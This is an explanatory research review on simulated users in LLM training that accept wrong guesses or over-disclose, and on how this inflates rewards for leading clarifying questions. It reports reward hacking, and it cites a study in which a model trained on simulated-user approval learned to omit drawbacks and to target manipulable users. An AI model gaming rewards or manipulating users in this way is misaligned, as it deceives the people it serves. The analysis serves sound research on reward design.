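# Simulated users that agree too readily, and how they reward leading clarifying questions

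## Simulated users and the questions put to them

A simulated user is a language model, or a program built on one, that writes the user's turns in a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to train and test assistants, mainly on tasks that take several turns, such as changing a flight or making sense of a vague request. A vague request often calls for a clarifying question, which the assistant asks to learn what the user wants before it answers or acts. If the simulated user agrees with whatever the question suggests, or reveals everything it knows with little prompting, the assistant can score well without learning to find out what the user wants.

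Rule-based programs simulated users in dialogue research long before language models did, and for much the same reason. Training takes a great many conversations, and people are slow and expensive. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a simulator also spares real people the risks of talking to a half-trained model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two jobs a simulator can do: writing the user's turns and rating the assistant afterwards. Clarifying questions depend on the first job, because the simulator has to write the answers.

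### From hidden intent to score

The loop starts with a hidden intent, the goal or preferences that the designer gives the simulated user but not the assistant. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants for airlines and shops, one simulated customer wants to postpone a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia by a day and take the cheapest economy flight. Suh and colleagues instead derived intents by having a language model summarise what people wanted in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

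The simulated user opens the conversation with a request that reveals only part of the intent. The assistant sees the request but not the intent. It can act at once, by answering or by using a tool such as the booking database, or it can ask a clarifying question. If it asks, the simulated user replies based on the intent and the conversation so far, and the assistant again chooses between asking and acting. The conversation ends when the simulated user produces a stop marker or when it reaches a set length, which was five user turns in Suh and colleagues' experiments.

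τ-bench gives a score of one or zero by comparing the final state of the database with the state that the right actions would have produced. Suh and colleagues averaged marks out of ten from two language models, both with access to the hidden intent. Other designs score the question itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate question-asking model and rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability that model gave to the true goal, with zero reward for asking nothing.

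Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change a model's behaviour. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a rule or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the score came from doing the task.

A question's score depends on the reply, which the simulated user writes. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which also rewards questions for the information they bring in, replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller open models and kept every other setting fixed. The assistant's F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) fell from 0.795 to 0.783 with the 7-billion-parameter model and to 0.677 with the 3-billion-parameter model. In a hand check of eight ambiguous cases, the larger of these two models gave a reply that fitted the hidden intent every time,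 and the smaller did so once. Eight cases is a small sample, but the direction of the result makes sense, because a reply that contradicts the intent lowers the score of a good question. A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues warn that if it reveals the goal even in reply to generic questions, the assistant tends to collect reward without learning to clarify.

### A typical simulator prompt

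Most simulated users are ordinary assistant models with a prompt that assigns them the part. τ-bench's prompt is a good specimen, and Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, reproduce it in full. It opens by telling the model that it is a user interacting with an agent, inserts the hidden intent as an "instruction", and continues with six rules:

- Write one line at a time.
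- Do not give away the whole instruction at once, only what the current step needs.
- Do not make up information that the instruction lacks. If the agent asks for an order number and the instruction has none, say that you do not remember it or do not have it.
- Produce the stop marker once the goal is met.
- Put the instruction into your own words.
- Sound natural, and keep to any personality in the instruction.

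The simulated user's prompt has no rule for when the agent guesses wrong. The closest is the ban on inventing information, but in its example the agent asks for an order number. An agent can also supply a number and ask the user to confirm it. A simulated user that says yes has arguably not invented anything, since the number came from the agent. A careful reader of the ban would still object to a wrong number, but the prompt doesn't require this.

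Prompts for simulated users commonly omit any instruction to correct a question that has the wrong answer built into it. The prompt in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) has much the same rules: reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and tell the agent when you have no answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) contains a prompt made specifically for clarifying questions, but it too lacks that instruction. It reminds the model that it knows what it meant, limits its answer to one sentence drawn from the background information, and gives it a fixed reply to dismiss any question that the background cannot answer.

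Simulated users do not always follow the rules they are given. *AURA* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 airline conversations from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The simulator departed from its instructions in 11 of them. Its faults included volunteering information, leaving out details, and misreading or contradicting the instructions.

### Five ways to ask about a table

Suppose a simulated user types "book me a table for Friday", and the hidden intent is dinner for four at eight o'clock, with no seating preference. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, a faithful reply keeps to that intent, while an acquiescent reply agrees with whatever the question suggests, whether or not it matches the intent.

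| Kind of question | Wording | Faithful reply | Acquiescent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What time would you like? | Eight o'clock. | Eight o'clock. |
| Neutral choice | Is that for lunch or dinner? | Dinner. | Either is fine. |
| Confirmation question | Is it for two people? | No, four. | Yes. |
| Leading question | You'll want a table for two, right? | No, there are four of us. | Yes, that's right. |
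| Question with a presupposition | What time should I book the table for two? | Eight, but there are four of us. | Eight o'clock. |

The two replies to the open question are the same because the question doesn't suggest an answer to agree with. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) uses a classification in which open questions let the answerer choose a direction and don't hint at a preferred answer.

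A multiple-choice question is neutral only if the true answer is among the options. "Seven o'clock or nine?" assumes that the user wants one of those times, and an agreeable user will pick one even if neither is right. Allowing answers that aren't listed helps. The question-sorting prompt in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) counts a list as open-ended if it introduces its items with words like "such as" or ends in a catch-all like "other", and as closed if it restricts the user to A, B or C.

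Confirmation questions name one candidate answer and ask whether it is right. They are useful when the assistant has good grounds for its guess, because the user can confirm it with one word. But a faithful simulated user and an overly agreeable one will both say "yes" to a correct guess, so only a wrong guess can distinguish them.

A question is leading when its wording favours one answer. Ending it with "right?" is enough to make it leading. Parikh (2026) observes in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* that such tags add no information about the decision and only show which answer the speaker wants.

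Presuppositions are a less obvious way to lead a user. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, as "What time should I book the table for two?" assumes a party of two. People often ask such questions without meaning to steer anyone. For *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), two annotators examined 100 unanswerable questions from a question-answering dataset, all beginning with words like "who" or "which", and agreed in 30 cases that an unverifiable presupposition could explain the failure. In the dialogues annotated for *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021), yes/no questions tended to be confirmations, while questions with "what" or "which" tended to be genuine queries. The table question has the form of a query but also assumes a party size that the user hasn't been asked to confirm, so a developer who screens an assistant's questions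 by form alone will miss it.

### Three tendencies under one complaint

Complaints that simulated users are "too cooperative" cover three tendencies that need separate treatment. The simplest is agreeing when the assistant makes a false proposal, meaning a candidate answer that contradicts the user's hidden intent or that nothing in the intent supports. For example, a table for two contradicts the intent if the user wants a different party size. A table on the terrace is unsupported if the user has no view on seating, and the faithful reply to "You'd like to sit outside, right?" is then "I don't mind". Agreeing to sit outside does less harm than agreeing to the wrong party size, but it still records a preference the user doesn't have.

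When a simulated user accepts an answer presupposed by a question, the error is harder to detect than a mistaken yes. If a question about the time of a booking assumes the wrong party size, the reply "Eight o'clock" is true and answers the question, but it leaves the party size uncorrected. An evaluator who searches transcripts for mistaken yeses will miss this error.

Over-disclosure means truthfully revealing more of the hidden intent than the question asked for. If the assistant asks only for a time, an over-disclosing user replies, "eight o'clock, dinner, four of us". Zhou and colleagues contrast a simulated customer who gives a full name, email address, order number and order date all at once with a real one who asks for help with a return "under Sarah". In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), the model DeepSeek answered other models' questions on a person's behalf, and its answers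 commonly listed all the person's goals.

Simulated users can also disclose a preference too early. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who asked for a female voice while setting up a voice assistant and accepted a Colombian one. Only after trouble with that voice did the user ask for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user asked for the later choice straight away. The real user had formed the preference along the way rather than hiding it, whereas the simulator started with the finished intent.

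Whether a simulated user discloses too much depends partly on how broadly one reads the question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a simulated user instructed to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time. A judge model checked 667 of its answers to one trained assistant and found two or more hidden details in 31 per cent of them. Nearly all of those details fell under a topic the assistant had raised, so the simulator had volunteered little and had mostly interpreted broad questions broadly.

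Some designers make sure the simulated user reveals its whole intent. Shim and colleagues wanted every task in their tests to be solvable, so they added a module that tracks which pieces of the intent the simulated user has passed on. If the simulated user tries to finish early, the module adds the missing pieces to its message. This is reasonable for measuring how assistants cope with difficult users, but it would defeat the purpose of training an assistant to ask questions, since the assistant gets the whole intent whether or not it asks.

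The three should be kept apart because fixing one may not fix the others. τ-bench's rule against giving everything away addresses over-disclosure but not false agreement. Deng and colleagues went further and trained with a "strict" simulated user that reveals task information only when the question is specific and relevant. But "a table for two, right?" is both specific and relevant, and a rule about how much to reveal does not settle how the simulated user should respond when the guess is wrong.

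### Acquiescence and sycophancy

Acquiescence is agreeing with what a question suggests, regardless of whether it is true. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the term comes from survey research, where it describes people's tendency to agree with statements whatever they believe. Sycophancy is an assistant's failing towards its user. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5.

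Sycophancy means that the assistant defers to the user. In acquiescence and the acceptance of presuppositions, the user defers to the assistant, and over-disclosure involves no deference. The errors are also judged differently. Anyone can check the subtraction, but recognizing that a table for two is wrong requires knowing the user's hidden intent, which outside the laboratory is in a real person's head. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) likewise distinguishes research on how a model reacts when the user disagrees from research on how the user reacts when the model disagrees. A developer therefore cannot infer from a model's good results on sycophancy tests that it will simulate users well.

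The tendencies may still share a cause. One hypothesis is that training a model to be a helpful assistant teaches it to accommodate the other party, keep the task moving and give complete answers, and that a short role-playing prompt does not remove these habits. A model playing the user would then accommodate the assistant by agreeing with its guesses, and would disclose too much by answering too completely. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that assistant models playing users let the assistant divert them from their intent more readily than models trained on real users' messages did. They also hypothesize a link to sycophancy. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on the same dialogue once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the difference between its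 internal activations as a "user direction". Traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative" pointed away from this direction, which fits the hypothesis, but "deferential" pointed towards it, which does not obviously fit. Their experiments concerned writing style, giving up and playing a struggling student, not how simulated users respond to wrong guesses.

Other findings count against the hypothesis. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, models tended to answer "no" to English questions, whether or not "no" meant disagreement. Parikh found that many newer models agree less often when a question ends in "right?", although nearly all agree more when the user states a preference. Those models were answering as themselves, but the models in Huang's study were playing users, and most of them disputed what the assistant had said more often than the real users had at the same point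 in the same conversations.

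## How an accepted guess turns into reward

Suppose the user wants one of four things, A, B, C or D, and the assistant has no reason to favour any of them. It asks, "You want A, right?" If the hidden intent is A, the simulated user always says yes. If it isn't, the simulated user still says yes with probability α, the false-acceptance rate, and otherwise says no without adding what it does want. As α rises, the question looks more useful to the assistant even though the answers give it less information.

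### Four intents and one leading question

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is the negative sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. Four equally likely intents have an entropy of −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, three have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and a single certain intent has 0 bits. Information gain is how much an answer reduces entropy, averaged over the answers the user might give.

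If the user is truthful, α = 0. A quarter of the time the answer is yes, which removes all 2 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise the answer is no, which leaves B, C and D and removes 2 − 1.585 = 0.415 bits. The average is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.81 bits. Here this is both the apparent information gain, which is the fall in the assistant's measured uncertainty when it assumes each answer is truthful, and the true information gain, which is how much the answer reveals about the hidden intent given how this user answers questions.

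The two differ when α = 0.5. The user now says yes whenever A is true (probability 0.25) and half the time when it isn't (0.375), so the total probability of a yes is 0.625. The assistant still treats every yes as proof that A is true, so its apparent gain is 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 0.415 = 1.41 bits.

Someone who knew the user's habits would interpret a yes differently. The chance of hearing a yes is 0.625, with 0.25 coming from cases where A is true and 0.125 from each of the other three intents. Dividing by 0.625 gives a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, with an entropy of 1.92 bits, so a yes removes less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty. A no still rules out A and leaves 1.585 bits. The average left over is 0.625 × 1.92 + 0.375 × 1.585 = 1.80 bits, so the true gain is 0.20 bits.

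At α = 1 the user always says yes. The apparent gain reaches its maximum of 2 bits, and the true gain is zero.

An open question, "Which of the four do you want?", is worth 2 bits on both measures if the user answers truthfully. The leading question matches its apparent gain only at α = 1, so an assistant choosing between these two would have little reason to lead. But open questions seldom settle everything in one reply. A narrower neutral question, "Is it one of A and B, or one of C and D?", is worth exactly 1 bit with a truthful user, compared with 0.81 for the leading question. Once α passes about 0.16, the leading question has the higher apparent gain. At α = 0.5, its apparent gain is 1.41 bits to the neutral question's 1, but its true gain is a fifth of the neutral question's.

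It matters here that the user rejects a wrong guess with only a "no". A faithful user who hears the wrong party size will often correct it ("No, four"). If every no comes with the right answer, each reply appears to settle the party size, and the leading question has an apparent gain of 2 bits whatever α is. Its true gain falls from 2 bits at α = 0 to 0.80 at α = 0.5. Apparent gain then cannot distinguish the leading question from the open one.

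### Scoring the probability given to the true intent

Deng and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on the hidden intent. A simple version divides the probability that the assistant gives to the true intent after the answer by the probability it gave before, then takes the logarithm. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) scores agents' stated beliefs with a logarithmic rule of this kind. The rule is "proper", meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds.

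An assistant that became certain of A after a false yes would give the truth a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* avoids this by putting a floor under the log-probability. In the four-intent example, suppose instead that after a yes the assistant puts 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each other intent, and that after a no it puts a third on each of B, C and D. Every intent started at 0.25, so there are three possible scores:

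- A is true and the user says yes: log₂ (0.97 / 0.25) = +1.96 bits.
- A is false and the user says no: log₂ (0.333 / 0.25) = +0.415 bits.
- A is false and the user says yes: log₂ (0.01 / 0.25) = −4.64 bits.

At α = 0.5, these have probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so the average is 0.49 + 0.16 − 1.74, or about −1.1 bits.

| α | Chance of a yes | Apparent gain | True gain | Score on the true intent | Same score with losses set to zero |
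|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.41 | 0.20 | −1.10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.99 | 0.49 |

The score stays above zero until α reaches about 0.21. Above that, the assistant loses more from its misplaced confidence than it gains from the answers. At α = 0.5, an assistant that accounted for the user's tendency to accept wrong guesses, and so assigned A a probability of only 0.4 after a yes, would earn exactly the true gain of 0.20 bits.

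The last column corresponds to a choice made in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to play Twenty Questions against a simulated user who knew a secret word. Each question earned a reward for raising the probability that the model gave to the right word, measured on the logarithmic scale above, with no penalty for lowering it. In the four-intent example, this turns the leading question's loss of 1.1 bits into a gain of 0.64. The neutral question still earns more, at 1 bit, so this change alone doesn't favor leading questions, but it removes the penalty for a falsely accepted guess.

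Without the cut-off, large negative values outweighed the reward for winning and made training less effective. The full reward also included winning the game and a penalty for taking many turns, so bad guesses could still lower the total. The larger of the two trained models won 33.7 per cent of held-out games, against 24.4 per cent for the same model trained without the belief reward. Its success rate stayed between 31 and 38 per cent when Auzina and colleagues swapped in other simulated users, which suggests that it had not merely learned the quirks of one. However, a simulated user is less likely to agree too readily in Twenty Questions than when asked about someone's preferences, because a question like "Is it an animal?" has a factual answer.

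### What the reward is checked against

Designers check rewards for clarifying questions against different things, and what they check against largely determines which faults in the simulated user can inflate the reward. Besides false acceptance and over-disclosure, the table includes a simulated user that changes its goal, accepting A and then behaving as if it had wanted A all along.

| Reward checked against | False acceptance | Over-disclosure | Change of goal |
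|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own uncertainty | Inflates it | Inflates it | Inflates it |
| The simulated user's satisfaction | Inflates it if the user judges by what it accepted | Inflates it | Inflates it |
| A judge reading the transcript | Inflates it | Inflates it | Inflates it unless the user visibly contradicts itself |
| The hidden intent | Lowers it | Inflates it | Lowers it if the intent stays fixed |

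Published methods measure the assistant's own uncertainty in several ways. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models. Five language models answer the same vague request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups indicates how ambiguous the request is. The pipeline then adds a clarifying question and a simulated reply, has the five models answer again, and scores the question by how much the entropy falls. It repeats this for three questions and keeps the one with the largest fall as training data.

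A single language model call generates both the question and the user's reply, with no hidden intent that the reply could contradict. A reply that accepts an arbitrary guess could therefore bring the five models into agreement just as well as one that reflects a real preference. The method does help a model choose what to ask about. On one test set, a model trained on questions selected this way asked about the right aspect of the request 55 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent without the selection. But the tests compared questions with reference questions or with other models' outputs, and no user with a fixed intent answered them, so leading wording would have gone unnoticed.

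*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) rates questions in a game where one model tries to identify an object known to another. A third model reads each exchange and scores how strongly it supports concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". These scores update a set of beliefs, and the question's rating is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old, which measures how much they changed. An alternative rating uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to count how many candidate objects remain after the answer. Neither rating compares the beliefs with the hidden object.

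Both ratings predicted success. Games were 43 per cent shorter with a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief measure, and 19 per cent shorter with the same increase in the ConceptNet measure. This is weaker support than it seems for using the ratings as rewards, because a game counted as a success when the answering model replied "Correct" to a guess. An answerer that accepted wrong guesses would both shorten the games and raise the ratings, so the correlation could hold even if many of the guesses were wrong. Hutson and colleagues also found that requiring open questions raised one model's success rate from 39 to 97 per cent. This fits the four-intent example, in which the open question yielded 2 bits, although an open question also gives the answerer more room to reveal too much.

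Measures of how far the assistant's beliefs move have a further weakness when the simulated user changes its goal. Suppose the user says yes to A and then yes to B, and each time the assistant assigns probability 0.97 to the option just accepted. Entropy is the same after both answers, so a reward for falling entropy adds nothing for the second. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs is 6.3 bits, more than three times the uncertainty at the start. Viteri and colleagues prove more generally that, for some rewards based on changes in belief, the highest-scoring strategy collects less evidence than another available strategy.

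*Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) uses information gain to plan questions during a conversation rather than to train a model. For each possible question, the planner sorts the remaining candidates by whether they would get a yes or a no, and calculates the information gain from the split. This calculation assumes truthful answers, so "You want A, right?" would score 0.81 bits whatever α was. The planner then lowers the scores of uneven splits, which cuts the 0.81 to 0.36 and leaves an even split at 1, so it avoids guessing at single candidates while many remain. It starts to name candidates when at most two are left or 60 per cent of the turns have been used.

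Success in this system depends on the simulated user's confirmation, which also gives the preceding questions a bonus in similar future cases. In the medical version, the prompt requires over-disclosure. The simulated patient must not reveal the disease until the doctor mentions it, but if the doctor asks about its symptoms, the patient must reply "You are right" and name it. On a test set with five diseases, the system with GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis 99 per cent of the time in about two turns. Separating five equally likely diseases with truthful yes/no answers would take at least 2.3 questions on average. But the patient's opening complaint also narrows the possibilities, so the figures don't show how much the scripted disclosure contributed.

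A simulated user that rates the assistant at the end may judge a booking against its hidden intent and mark it down if it is wrong. If the user judges by what it agreed to, its mistaken agreement carries over into the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking, and the assistant's advice affected what they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and it involved no clarifying questions, but it shows how a user whose choices shift with the conversation can reward the assistant for shifting them.

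A judge without access to the hidden intent sees a question, a yes, and an action that matches the yes, so the exchange looks like good clarification. Deng and colleagues compared a version trained on the true goal with one trained on marks from a model that judged the quality of the questions. Both versions led to success in 18.3 per cent of shopping tasks of the kind used in training. On 50 unfamiliar airline tasks, the version trained on the judge's marks led to success in 8.0 per cent, against 17.3 per cent for the version trained on the true goal and 14.3 per cent with no clarifying questions. It also asked more than twice as many questions. The experiment didn't measure false acceptance, so it shows only that questions can earn good marks without helping. A judge that has the hidden intent, like the ones Suh and colleagues used, belongs in the last row of the table.

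When the reward is tied to the user's hidden intent, a false yes lowers it by moving the assistant away from the truth. Over-disclosure moves the assistant towards the truth and raises the reward, even if the question had nothing to do with what the user disclosed. Suppose the assistant asks, "When do you need it?", which has no bearing on the choice between A, B, C and D. The user replies, "By Friday, and I want C." If the assistant's probability for C rises from 0.25 to 0.97, the question earns 1.96 bits. The assistant has gained information, but the credit goes to a question that didn't ask for it. If the user does this every time, every question earns about the same reward, so the assistant learns to ask questions but doesn't learn which ones to ask.

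Deng and colleagues' strict simulated user is meant to prevent this, and *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), which builds on their reward, uses one too. Other rewards in this group have the same exposure in different forms:

- *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question for the number of hidden details it brings out, up to a limit per turn. The limit is there to stop one very productive question from dominating training, but it also caps what over-disclosure can earn.
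- *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) has a model with access to the hidden information list the sentences it would cite in answering, and rewards the question on that basis. A very broad question could draw a long list. "A table for two, right?" and "How many people?" would presumably draw the same sentence, so this reward doesn't favour leading questions but doesn't discourage them either.
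- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* has a frozen model score the gain on the true answer, so that the measure doesn't drift as the assistant changes.

A reward of this kind also needs a fixed record of the user's intent. If the designer instead asks the simulated user for its goal at the end and scores against the answer, the reward depends on trusting the user again, and a change of goal can inflate it.

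### How training enlarges a small opening

A slight advantage for leading questions can grow large over a training run. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how behaviours spread in reinforcement learning with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a behaviour that an attempt either shows or doesn't, such as asking a leading question, it reduces to

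change in share = x (1 − x) (w₁ − w₀),

where x is the share of attempts with a leading question, and w₁ and w₀ are the average factors by which one training step multiplies the probability of attempts with and without one. Suppose each step makes leading questions 5 per cent likelier relative to the rest, and they start at 1 per cent of attempts. After 100 steps they make up 57 per cent, and after 200 steps 99 per cent. The advantage wouldn't stay constant in a real run, but the compounding is the same.

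If x is zero, the change is zero, because training can't reinforce something the model never tries. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the starting model's chance of producing a behaviour as decisive for what reinforcement learning can achieve. Questions that name a candidate are common from the start. In Hutson and colleagues' games, where questions could take any form, 94 per cent were yes/no and 22 per cent were direct guesses at the object.

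The training algorithm can also magnify small differences in reward. Many current methods, including the one Deng and colleagues used, sample a group of attempts at the same point in a task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of eight questions, seven neutral ones earn 1 bit each and one leading question gets a yes and earns 2. The leading question then scores +2.65 and the others −0.38. If it had earned 1.1 bits instead, the scores would have been practically the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

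When the user says no, the leading question gains 0.415 bits and scores −2.65, so in such groups it comes out ahead on average when the user says yes more than half the time. That happens when α exceeds one third, which is higher than the 0.16 at which its average apparent gain overtakes the neutral question's. The threshold therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the simulated user.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it ignored them. Here the assistant deferred to the user, whereas a simulated user that agrees too readily defers to the assistant. But the reward worked similarly, because a shortcut that was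 rewarded often enough displaced the skill the designers wanted.

Leading questions can still be rewarded when the average false-acceptance rate is low, because the rate can vary by topic. Suppose a simulated user accepts every false proposal on one topic in twenty and none elsewhere, which averages to 5 per cent. Across all topics, leading questions have a lower apparent gain than the neutral question. On that one topic, however, their apparent gain is 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the neutral question. An assistant that can recognise the topic does best by asking leading questions there and neutral ones everywhere else. Williams and colleagues observed this kind of targeting when only 2 per cent of their simulated users were open to manipulation. The trained model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and behaved normally with the rest.

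## How real and simulated users respond to suggestions

Real users also sometimes accept wrong guesses, because they are being polite, misremember details or haven't fully understood the question. A simulated user that never accepted a wrong guess would therefore be unrealistic. To judge whether a simulator agrees too readily, a developer first needs to know how often real users accept wrong guesses.

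### How often people go along with a suggestion

Survey researchers have studied acquiescence for decades. Krosnick (1999), whom *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites, puts the effect at around 10 per cent. One explanation is that respondents don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Survey designers therefore prefer "Is the weather good or bad?" to "Is the weather good?" But surveys often ask for opinions that respondents have barely thought about. A user who has invited three friends to dinner knows the table is for four, and should find it easier to reject an assistant's wrong guess.

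Suggestions can also change what people think they remember. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked a second group the same question with the word "hit", and asked a third group nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32 per cent of the "smashed" group said yes, more than double the 14 per cent of the "hit" group and the 12 per cent of the third. The students were recalling a film rather than stating what they wanted, so these rates may not apply to clarifying questions.

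Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, ran an online experiment in which each participant read the title and description of an Amazon product before they disappeared from the screen. A search system then tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it, and the participant answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". In one version, with 53 participants, the system replaced wrong answers with the correct ones before choosing its next question, and 17.3 per cent of the participants' answers contradicted the product description. In the other version, with 48 participants, the system used the answers as given, and 12.2 per cent were wrong. In both versions, nearly 10 per cent of answers were "not sure".

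Zou and colleagues didn't separate wrong yeses from wrong noes, so these figures allow only a rough estimate of how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The system chose questions that split the likely products as evenly as possible, so a reasonable assumption is that the right answer was "no" about half the time. On that assumption, people accepted 12 to 17 per cent of wrong suggestions if they made both kinds of mistake equally often, and 24 to 35 per cent if every mistake was a wrong yes.

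Even the lower range matters for training. In the example with four intents, the leading question began to show a higher apparent information gain than the neutral one at a false-acceptance rate of about 16 per cent. A simulator that matched human error rates could therefore still reward leading questions if the reward calculation treated every answer as accurate.

A few questions drew almost only wrong answers, and some participants made many more mistakes than others. A simulator that gave wrong answers at random could match the average error rate but miss these differences between questions and participants. People spent an average of 7.1 seconds on wrong answers, 6.6 on right ones and 10.8 on "not sure", so they don't seem to have hesitated much over their mistakes.

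When the system relied on wrong answers, the average number of questions per product rose from 11.4 to 21. The share of participants who stopped because they had found the product fell from 77 to 38 per cent.

People who know what they want can also reject guesses readily. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, sorted crowd workers' replies in two collections of clarifying questions about web searches. In a typical case, a worker knew that the searcher wanted an anti-spyware program called Defender and was asked, "Are you interested in a television series?" Between 55 and 58 per cent of the replies amounted to "no", and only 18 to 20 per cent to "yes". A high share of noes is to be expected, because the searches were ambiguous and many questions were guesses at one of several meanings. The counts don't show how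 many of the yeses were false.

### People and simulators in the same service tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench and collected three human conversations for each of its 165 tasks. They then had 31 models play the same customers. The assistant, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

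Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. The four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters made them harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

Simulated users gave the assistant more information than real users did. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1 per cent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier needed eight turns and answered "I am not sure" when the assistant asked about the order. GPT-4o finished the same task in three. Its messages were also polite 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent for people's.

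None of these figures measures how often a user accepts a wrong guess. One group of measures in the study, called "clarification", covers the user's expressions of uncertainty ("maybe", "not sure"), expressions of certainty, objections such as "are you sure?", and questions to the assistant. A program finds these by matching words and phrases, without checking whether the assistant had proposed anything. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages, twice the human rate, but a simulated user can hedge often and still accept a wrong guess.

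In one of the study's sample conversations, the assistant was trying to find a customer's trip from New York to Chicago and opened the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer said it was wrong, and later refused to confirm changes to another reservation. When GPT-4o played the same customer, the assistant told it that a reservation was for Seattle to Dallas. GPT-4o apologised, admitted that it didn't know which reservation was right, and asked the assistant to add three bags to the Seattle booking anyway. Zhou and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

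The human success rate describes fairly conscientious role-players, because an automatic judge removed human conversations that showed little effort or invented details. People also often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They considered the assistant successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored zero, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that scored one.

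When GPT-5.1 rated the assistant in place of the people, its overall ratings were higher than theirs by 18 per cent of the scale, although its ratings of task success were slightly lower. A reward based on a simulated user's satisfaction could therefore be too high even when the simulator imitates a user well.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the gap between real and simulated users depends on which people take part. They ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and user, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so success with the simulated user averages 50 per cent by design. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of the 18 tasks with the same assistant.

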